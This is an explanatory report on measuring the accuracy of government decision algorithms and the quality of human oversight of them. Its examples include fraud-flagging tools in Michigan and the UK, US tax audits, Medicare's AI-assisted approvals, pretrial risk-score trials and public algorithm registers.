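Software that checks claims for fraud can flag a fraudulent claim (a true positive) or an honest one (a false positive). It can also pass an honest claim (a true negative) or a fraudulent one (a false negative). Accuracy is the share of all claims that the software gets right, and when fraud is rare, nearly all of those are honest claims that it passed.

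Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraud and clears 95% of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The software is right about 94,950 claims, so the office can truthfully call it 95% accurate. But 4,950 of the 5,850 flagged claims, or 85%, are honest. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate and catch no fraud.

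The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones, so two thirds of its flags would be right. An office that tests a tool on unusually risky claims should therefore expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong when it applies the tool to everyone.

The tool in the example could still be worth using. If officials checked 5,850 claims at random, they would find about 59 frauds instead of 900, so the software is roughly 15 times better than chance. Whether that justifies 4,950 needless checks depends on what the office does to the people it flags, since a phone call to confirm an address is a minor inconvenience but a stopped payment may leave someone unable to pay rent.

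### Errors that agencies do not see

Offices rarely have all four numbers in the table. This office investigates the 5,850 flagged claims and pays the rest, so it never learns about the 100 frauds it missed. It could check a random sample of unflagged claims, but in a sample of 1,000 it would expect to find only about one fraud.

Appeals reveal some false positives, but many people never appeal, and the rules sometimes make appealing difficult. In 2026 Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR, in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a provider can appeal a refusal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. If a clinic won't risk providing a treatment without being paid, nobody can appeal, and a wrong refusal never appears in the appeal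 figures.

Sometimes the right answer is disputed. Two officials may disagree about whether someone had a good reason to leave a job, and an appeal judge may disagree with both. Agencies often settle this by treating the official's decision as correct, so a tool counts as right whenever an official agrees with it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that claimants had committed fraud, with no person checking the result. The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

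Appeals provided the first public evidence of how often Michigan's automated unemployment claims system was wrong about fraud. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Two months later the auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

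The agency then reviewed 22,427 of the cases with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, demanded a review of the rest, and the agency agreed. By August 2017 it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them (70%), as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported. The refunds came to more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

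Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a different percentage. It counts 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, but reports that the review reversed 85% of the accusations. Both percentages can be right if the 85% covers only the cases that the computer decided alone. Government Technology reported that about 28,000 other findings had involved some human work and had a lower error rate. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had so far reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. If the agency reversed 85% of one group and 47.5% of the other, about 38,000 cases were fully automated and 25,000 were not, which is close to the agency's own count.

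On that reading, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of the findings that people had worked on were still wrong. The appeals made the problem look somewhat worse than it was, since 92% of the people who appealed won, compared with 70% of those whose cases the agency reopened without an appeal. But they were still a good warning 18 months before the full count.

The review covered only people the agency had accused, so it could not show how much fraud the system missed. A reversed fraud finding also doesn't prove that the payment was correct, because an agency can overpay someone through an honest mistake. Michigan had stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015 and made the change binding when it settled a federal lawsuit (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*,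 2017). None of this would have appeared in the US inventory, which covers only federal agencies.

### Fraud flags in British benefits

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a scoring tool to choose which Housing Benefit claims (help with rent) council staff should review. It adopted the tool after a pilot in which 64% of the flagged claims were being paid the wrong amount. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the results from normal use under freedom-of-information law. Its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that only about one in three flagged claims was being paid the wrong amount. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) gives the yearly figures as 37%, 34% and 37%.

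Officials spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing. The reviews as a whole returned £2.71 for every pound spent in 2021–22, so the tool could be wrong about two thirds of the people it flagged and still save money. The published figures don't show why the tool did so much worse than in the pilot. If the pilot used riskier claims than the full caseload, the arithmetic above predicts this drop. The tool uses no machine learning, so it may well fall outside an inventory limited to AI.

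DWP also has a machine-learning model that scores requests for advances, which are loans against a person's first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An official reviews each high-risk request before anyone is paid. DWP first analysed whether the model treated groups differently in February 2024. The public learned the result when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom-of-information law, as Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. DWP published the next analysis itself, in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It covers the year to March 2025 and compares groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often officials then refused them.

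| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag led to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

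People aged 55 to 65 got more flags than people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those flags led to a refusal, so the model must have wrongly flagged the older group more than 2.8 times as often. Officials confirmed about the same share of flags for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so it wrongly flagged them more than twice as often too.

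DWP sees it as a good sign when the two numbers for a group move in the same direction, so it rated the result for couples as good because both numbers are below one. Yet a flag on a couple was only a quarter as likely to lead to a refusal as a flag on a single person, which suggests that the model is quite poor at judging couples. DWP accepted that the numbers for the older age groups and non-UK nationals were inconsistent and said it would retrain the model.

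In all of these figures, a refusal counts as proof that the flag was right. DWP has reduced one source of bias by not showing officials the risk score or telling them that the model sent them the request. But the analysis doesn't include a second check on whether their refusals were correct.

#### Three times better than what?

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random sample. For the comparison, officials check some requests that the model flagged as high-risk and some unflagged, low-risk ones, combined "in equal proportions". This presumably means the same fraction of each group, because if half of the sample were high-risk requests, the model could be at most twice as effective as the sample. DWP doesn't report how many frauds officials found among the unflagged requests.

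The multiple is hard to interpret without knowing how common fraud is. The invented tool at the start of this section is 15 times better than chance, yet 85% of its flags are wrong. DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid. If at most 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, no more than about 22% of the model's flags would be right. This ceiling is rough because DWP's estimate measures money, not requests, and leaves out fraud that its checks stopped.

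A wrong flag on an advance does less harm than one in Michigan, because the median delay for flagged requests that officials approved was one day. But the benefit is also small. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the model had led staff to reject around 7,000 requests in three years, saving less than £5 million, though he credited the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, added that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent.

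The tool's public register entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives the model's performance only as "around 3 times" that of a control group and withholds how often the department uses it. In July 2026 the department sent the committee a further assessment of the model's effectiveness, listed as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

That October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The answer seems to depend on the words "claims" and "investigation", since the advances model refers requests for advances to officials for review. A month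 later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making every decision.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also looked into foreign claimants' higher risk of being flagged. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 after DWP assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, according to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). A model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreign claimants more often if the information it does use differs between them and other claimants.

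### Race and US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so it can't use race to choose whom to audit. To look for a racial gap in audits, economists at Stanford and the US Treasury analysed more than 148 million anonymised returns and about 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year (Stanford HAI, 2023). They couldn't see race either, so they estimated a range for the gap instead of a single figure. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

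This is a gap in audit rates, not error rates, because the IRS could in principle have audited one group far more and found a real problem every time. Judging the selection requires knowing whether a different one would have found more unpaid tax.

The Earned Income Tax Credit is a benefit for low-paid workers. Elzayn and colleagues found that much of the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants came from a policy choice to look for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. They simulated auditing the same number of claimants, but selecting them by total unpaid tax. This selected fewer Black taxpayers and detected more unpaid tax. It also cost more per audit because it selected more returns with business income, which presumably takes longer to check than whether a child counts as a dependant.

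An agency that measured only how well the old selection method found excessive credit claims might have been satisfied with it. An accuracy figure depends on the target it is measured against, which someone in the agency has to choose. The US inventory form includes a question about the problem a tool is meant to solve, but none about what the tool was trained to predict.

### Medicare's AI-assisted approvals

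The Medicare pilot began on 1 January 2026 in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington), according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. In early figures from Texas, about 62% of providers' requests were initially approved, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

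Of every 100 requests, then, 38 failed at first, and physicians approved 22 of those, or 58%. That is not necessarily the AI's error rate. Some requests may have failed because the provider left out a document, and the published rates don't separate the software's part in the first answer from that of the staff. No one knows how many of the remaining 16 refusals were right.

Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but they cover a different mix of services, and one would expect a lower approval rate from a pilot that targets treatments Medicare suspects are wasteful. The Texas figures also cover only one state over a short period. Better data probably exist. For *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked two of the companies that run the reviews about refusals. Both referred the question to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid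 Services (CMS), the agency in charge, and one said that CMS tracks the refusal rate across the programme.

Approval rates don't measure delay, which is a separate harm. The Washington State Hospital Association collected data from 16 hospitals, and the Office of Senator Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* reports that patients there are waiting longer for care. Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals lose money from it, so both have an interest in the result, but CMS could check waiting times fairly easily.

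### How often people are wrong

The proper baseline for an AI tool is the error rate of the existing process, which can be surprisingly high. A tool that gets 10% of cases wrong may be an improvement if the office got 15% wrong before.

Social Security staff handle "critical payments" when, for example, someone's regular benefit hasn't arrived. In fiscal year 2023, staff inaccurately processed about 27,000 of roughly 71,000 such payments, according to SSA OIG's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026). Auditors also found errors by employees and systems in 75% of a sample of the penalties the agency imposes for false statements, according to SSA OIG's *Audit Finds Errors in Administrative Sanctions and Benefit Withholding Process* (2026). At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the inspector general estimated that staff had mishandled 34% of cases involving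 cuts to disability pay (9,300 of 27,100), according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*.

These figures don't describe government work in general, because inspectors tend to audit processes they already suspect. Inspectors also count missed notices and other procedural slips as well as wrong amounts. The Social Security penalties also involved errors by computer systems, so they don't show how often people working alone make mistakes. A fair baseline needs error rates for the same kind of decision, judged by the same rules.

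Some programmes have collected figures like that for decades. In food assistance (SNAP), officials check samples of cases to see how accurately each state decides who qualifies and for how much. The national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, down from 10.93% the year before, according to USDA (2026). The rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, and USDA (2025) stresses that it does not measure fraud. From fiscal 2028, states with rates above 6% will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits, according to Grocery Dive, which gives them a strong reason to care about errors and perhaps to contest how reviewers count them.

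The law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability claims that state offices approve, before paying them. This rule protects public money well but does nothing for people the offices wrongly refused, because it covers only approvals.

### Rechecking unemployment claims, step by step

Unemployment insurance has one of the most complete systems, because it checks refusals as well as payments. The programme is called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, and the federal government requires states to take part, as NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from a workers' rights group, explains. US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets out how it works:

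1. Every week, each state draws a random sample of the payments it made and the refusals it issued. Over a year this comes to at least 360 payments in the ten smallest states and 480 elsewhere, plus 150 of each of three kinds of refusal. The kinds are "monetary" (the person hadn't earned enough), "separation" (the way the person left the job) and "nonseparation" (anything else, such as not looking for work).
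2. A trained investigator reconstructs the claim, gathering facts from the claimant, employers and third parties. For a payment, the investigator checks everything that affects eligibility that week. For a refusal, the investigator checks only the reason the state gave.
3. The investigator records what the facts looked like before and after the investigation, and works out what the state should have paid.
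4. For each error, the investigator enters codes for its cause, who was responsible, how it came to light and what the agency had already done about it.
5. A supervisor signs off the case.
6. The department weights the results by the number of payments and refusals in each state to estimate error rates for all of them.

Investigators finished reviewing 97.8% of the sampled payments in the 2024 reporting year. They record about 110 pieces of information per case, including age, sex and race, so analysts can look for differences between groups.

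Investigators also have a code for cases where an appeal body overturns a finding they still think was right, and another for wrongful refusals that the state can no longer change because the deadline has passed. The department calculates two rates of wrongful refusal, one that counts every error and one that leaves out errors corrected by the agency or on appeal. The gap between the two rates shows how well the system corrects its errors.

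Estimates for a single state are imprecise. A US Department of Labor reporting template gives the example of a state with 128 completed monetary cases and a wrongful refusal rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 6% to 17%. National samples are much larger.

Sampling also misses anything outside the pool it draws from. The programme ran in Michigan throughout the MiDAS years, but it samples each week's payments and refusals, while MiDAS reopened cases going back to 2007. Some of the fraud findings may have entered the pool as refusals, but with so few cases sampled each year, a pattern would have been easy to overlook.

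### Adding AI to the form

The programme's form for paid claims records how the person filed, but has no field for whether software scored the claim or recommended an answer. Investigators can therefore estimate how often a state is wrong, but they cannot tell whether AI made errors more or less common.

A state would need to record which tool and version handled the claim, what the tool did (such as flagging the claim, ranking it or drafting the decision), what it recommended, and whether the official followed the recommendation. The list of error causes would also need a code for a wrong output that the official accepted.

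Most of this has to come from records that the state makes when it makes each decision. An investigator can phone an employer months later to ask why somebody lost a job, but can't reproduce a model's output once the state has retrained the model and the data have changed. The state would have to save the output with the claim, which may mean renegotiating its contract with the software supplier. It would also have to decide what counts as using AI, because an official who pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot may leave no record in the claims system.

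The existing samples would be small for this purpose. If a tool had been used on a fifth of a state's refusals of one kind, a year's sample would contain about 30 of them, so the department would have to combine several years, or several states with the same tool. The comparison could also make the tool look better than it is, because states are likely to give software the simple claims first and leave the hard ones to officials. The form would therefore have to record how the office decided which claims the tool handled. An office that had assigned it some claims at random would have by far the best evidence.

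## Finding out how AI changes officials' judgment

Agencies often justify leaving a tool out of the high-impact class by saying that a person makes the decision. This is usually true, but it doesn't show how much the software influences that person. An official can sign a decision without forming their own view, or may form one and then change it after seeing what the software suggests.

Automation bias means following a wrong output, even when other evidence in the file contradicts it. Selective adherence means following an output when it fits what the official already expects and discounting it when it doesn't. Officials can also neglect a sound output because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgment to software even when there is good evidence that the software is more accurate.

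*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of workers who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline, sums up earlier research on when people rely too much on software. Complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance, while having to answer for the decision reduces it. An agency needs to know whether its staff rely on the software too much or too little before it tries to fix the problem. Teaching staff to distrust the software would help an office that approves everything it suggests, but harm one that already ignores good advice.

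### Dutch experiments

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran a series of experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

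Their second experiment repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either software or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not appear in a third experiment, with civil servants. The researchers thought officials might have become wary after a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the strength of a discriminatory algorithm.

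The first result comes from a comparison with a human expert, so it shows only that officials gave software no extra deference for being software. It doesn't show that they resist bad advice, because they could defer too much to both experts and software and the experiment would still find no difference.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers on a mock system modelled on one the police were developing. Each officer read up to three crime reports (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects, one of which the system recommended. In some versions the recommendation matched what officers had said in interviews they would expect, such as robbers heading for the motorway, and in others it contradicted those expectations. The study also varied whether the system gave a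 reason.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched police intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

After adjusting for officers who answered more than once, Selten and colleagues estimated the effect of a mismatch at 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The effect of giving a reason was not statistically significant. The odds of following the recommendation were about 28% higher for each extra point of trust, though the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero.

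Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not blindly trust AI and are more prone to confirmation bias. The data support a weaker claim, because officers' trust in recommendations that went against their intuition was still above the middle of the scale, and they were using the system for the first time. The researchers note that automation bias appears mainly in fields such as aviation, where people have used reliable systems for years. They also left out a group of officers who had received no recommendation, because it did not bear on their hypotheses. That group would have helped show how much the system changed what officers did.

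An agency buying software may find that explanations don't fix bad oversight. Officers gave much the same trust scores whether or not they saw the system's reasoning. If their intuition is biased, a fair recommendation is unlikely to correct it, and they won't challenge a biased one that matches it.

### Judges with and without a risk score

Judges in some American courts have taken part in a stricter test involving the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for people who have just been arrested. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the chance that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to release the person without cash bail or to require it, but the judge makes the decision.

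In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it, so readers can compare how often the judge's decision matched it in each group. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

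| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge overrode 24.5% of the recommendations he or she saw and decided differently from 30.1% of those he or she never saw. The score's influence was the difference, 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement and disagreement would have happened without the software, so the override rate alone is weak evidence of the judge's independence. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the score made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others. An agency that tracked only the total would have concluded that the score had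 no effect.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better. When a judge releases someone, the court finds out whether the person turns up and stays out of trouble, but if the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The benefits office in the last section had the same problem with the fraud it never investigated.

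Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the score, judges release 600 people who go on to behave well, and with it they release 620. Because people were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number who would behave well if released, so the score must have spared about 20 people needless bail. The trial can't show how many people faced needless bail in total.

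Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found no significant change in the judge's wrong decisions, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime, even though the score influenced the judge. Their data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final results may differ.

They also asked how the recommendations would have done with no judge. The score alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, an open language model that they gave the same facts and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so its result is a poor guide to what a language model would do now. The comparison still shows why someone might want to keep a judge in charge even if the score doesn't make the judge more accurate.

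An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that seeing the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men rated as risky. This appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes. The PSA does not use a person's sex, so any widening came from how the judge responded to the score, which testing the software alone could not have revealed.

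#### The same score in Utah

The team then ran a larger trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges there make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain everything the judge had read. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges were much harsher than the recommendations. In 52.7% of cases without the score, the judge set cash bail although the recommendation was to release. With the score, the share fell to 46.1%.

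Judges in Utah departed from 51.7% of the recommendations they saw, counting disagreements in both directions, compared with 24.5% in Dane County. Although Utah's override rate was about twice as high, the score moved decisions towards the recommendation by about the same amount in both places, 6.0 points in Utah and 5.6 in Dane County. The local formulas differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Either way, the override rate mostly reflected how the judges' habits compared with the formula, and hardly reflected how much attention they paid to the formula.

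Utah's judges became more lenient, and whether that was an improvement depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what a person will do if released, so it can't distinguish people whom bail would keep from reoffending from people who would reoffend either way. Bail also does harm if it makes someone more likely to offend, or if the person wouldn't have offended anyway. Imai and colleagues tested many combinations of weights for these harms. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the wider the range of cases in which showing judges the score was better than not showing it.

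Both trials may understate the effect somewhat. The same judges saw the score in some cases and not in others, so they could have learned its patterns and applied them even in cases where they didn't see it.

#### After scores became compulsory

Trials are short, and judges know about them. Kentucky has a longer record because a 2011 law required judges there to consult a risk score when setting bail. The economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only a little and the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, but judges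 could also have been responding to facts missing from the data.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in courts and concluded that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Courts may be unusual because judges have legal training, a public role and the authority to disagree with the system, while a claims clerk may have to work through a queue, meet a target and explain to a manager any decision that departs from the system.

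### The argument over human oversight

Governments rely on human oversight as a safeguard when they use algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly lack the abilities this oversight requires. The policies relied on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, but Green found evidence that people often defer to bad outputs and override good ones.

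Green's second point is that if a policy treats a human reviewer as the remedy for a faulty tool, an agency can adopt the tool, add a reviewer and regard the problem as solved. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the people who bought the software. The Office of Personnel Management's hiring memorandum creates a version of this risk by letting independent human review take a tool out of the high-impact class.

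Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its kind of oversight works. The public would get to review that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

Some evidence suggests that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied call screeners who used a tool that scored the risk to a child. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They could check the score against the details of the call and the family's history.

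Oversight that catches some errors is better than none, and Michigan's fraud findings were probably wrong much less often when staff had some part in them. This doesn't count against Green, who isn't proposing to remove the people. An agency choosing a tool needs to know whether officials decide better with it than without it, and in Dane County they did not.

The most important question may be whether the official has independent evidence. The hotline workers did, but an officer who has only a score and a name cannot detect a wrong score, however careful. An agency can sometimes avoid the problem through design, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does by hiding its fraud model's score from the officials who check the flagged requests.

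### Losing the skill to check

Oversight also depends on officials staying good at the job the software helps with. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it.

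The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. A claims examiner who reads summaries for three years and then has to work from the medical file could show a similar drop, but bowel examinations depend on visual skills that may fade faster than knowledge of the rules.

Skill loss can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose officials got 8% of claims wrong before a tool arrived and get 5% wrong with it, an improvement of three points. Three years later, the agency tests them without the tool and finds they get 11% wrong. The tool now appears to reduce errors by six points, but three of those points come from skill the officials lost by using it. An agency can avoid this mistake by measuring its officials' error rate before launch and keeping the result.

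### What the inventories say about the reviewer

The US inventory has little space for information about how AI changes officials' judgment, so readers depend on whatever an agency chooses to write about its reviewers. In 2024, for example, the Department of Veterans Affairs compared its radiology tool, Nediser, to a trainee drafting reports for a senior radiologist. In 2025 it wrote only that a human is always in the loop.

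Anyone who knows how a hospital works can learn from the 2024 sentence that the software writes first, a senior doctor reads the draft with the scan, and the danger is that the doctor signs a draft that has missed something. They can also see how to test for this, by having radiologists read some scans before they see the draft. The 2025 sentence would be true whether radiologists studied every scan from scratch or approved drafts without opening the image. Nothing indicates that the software changed.

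Other entries are similar. Homeland Security wrote that one tool's results can serve only as "investigative leads" and can't determine enforcement action. That rule limits what analysts may do with a match but doesn't describe how they weigh one. Das and colleagues found that even the agencies that reported established training did not say what they taught operators about interpreting or overriding the output. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in Canada's register and found the same gap.

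Das and colleagues recommend that agencies describe the conditions of oversight in each inventory entry, including when the review happens, what evidence the reviewer gets, whether the reviewer can reject the output, and how much training and time the reviewer has. These details would be far more informative than the label "human in the loop." But an agency could meet every condition and still have reviewers who catch no errors, so it also needs to measure the results of the review.

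### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate is the obvious measure because case systems can usually count it, but it doesn't show whether officials catch the tool's errors. Suppose a tool recommends yes or no in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. Two offices use it, and each overrides 50 recommendations. Officials in Office A override exactly the 50 errors. Officials in Office B override at random, so they catch only two or three errors and reverse about 47 correct recommendations.

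| | Office A | Office B | Office that never overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 0 | about 95 | 50 |
| Accuracy when the tool is wrong | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Accuracy when the tool is right | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Office B would do better without its reviewers. Overriding the tool reduces mistakes only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, and reviewers need some skill to achieve that when the tool is right 95% of the time. So a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. A very low rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the tool's output, but it may also mean that the tool is good.

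Measuring how accurate officials are when the tool is wrong would distinguish the two offices. To do this, someone has to recheck a sample of cases without knowing what the tool recommended, including cases in which the official agreed with it. The sample has to be fairly large, because a tool with a 5% error rate would make only about ten errors in 200 randomly chosen cases. An agency could add old files with known answers to include more errors without risking a real person's claim.

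Asking officials to record a decision before they see the output reveals more, because it shows which way they moved. Suppose that officials working alone would get 80 of the 1,000 cases wrong, and the tool gets 50 wrong:

| First decision | Tool | Cases | After officials see the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 880 | All stay right |
| Wrong | Right | 70 | 50 corrected, 20 still wrong |
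| Right | Wrong | 40 | 25 hold firm, 15 change to the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | All stay wrong |

The officials end with 45 mistakes, fewer than they or the tool would make alone. The 15 who gave up a right answer showed automation bias, and the 20 who kept a wrong one neglected a correct output. The agency can also look for selective adherence by comparing groups of claimants. If officials switch to a suggested refusal twice as often for foreign claimants as for others with similar files, the suggestion is probably confirming something they already believed.

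Recording a decision before seeing the AI's output takes up much of the time the tool is supposed to save, so an agency would do it for a sample of cases. It also changes behaviour a little, since people who have written down an answer may be slower to change it. With a radiology tool like Nediser, the radiologist might only need to write a short note before the draft appears on the screen.

Time per case is even easier to measure, because most case systems already log when an official opens and closes a file. It can't show whether a decision was right, and an experienced official may be quick for good reasons. But if a file takes ten minutes to read and officials approve the software's suggestion after 40 seconds, they have not reviewed the record independently, even if the inventory entry states otherwise. The most useful comparison is between cases where the tool was wrong and cases where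 it was right. Officials usually slow down when they notice a problem, so if both kinds of case take the same 40 seconds, they are probably not noticing the tool's errors.

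## How the United Kingdom and Canada report

The British form covers how well a tool performs and what part a person plays in the decision. The US form has no field for performance and, since 2025, none for the person's role. Canada requires departments to score a system's likely impact before they use it in decisions about people, and the score determines which safeguards apply.

### The British standard

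British public bodies describe their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government first published in November 2021. A team fills in a template about one tool and sends it to the Government Digital Service, which posts the finished record in a repository on GOV.UK. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has two tiers. Tier 1 is a single sheet for the general public, with the tool's name, a short description and a contact address. Tier 2 has eight more sheets for specialist readers such as journalists and researchers. These sheets cover who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, the models and data behind it, and its risks.

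Very few bodies used the standard while it was voluntary. The Government Digital Service's May 2025 blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reports 59 published records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. So only about six existed in May 2024, two and a half years after the launch. The government had announced in February 2024 that central departments must use the standard, and the rollout began that March. By April 2026 the repository held 125 records.

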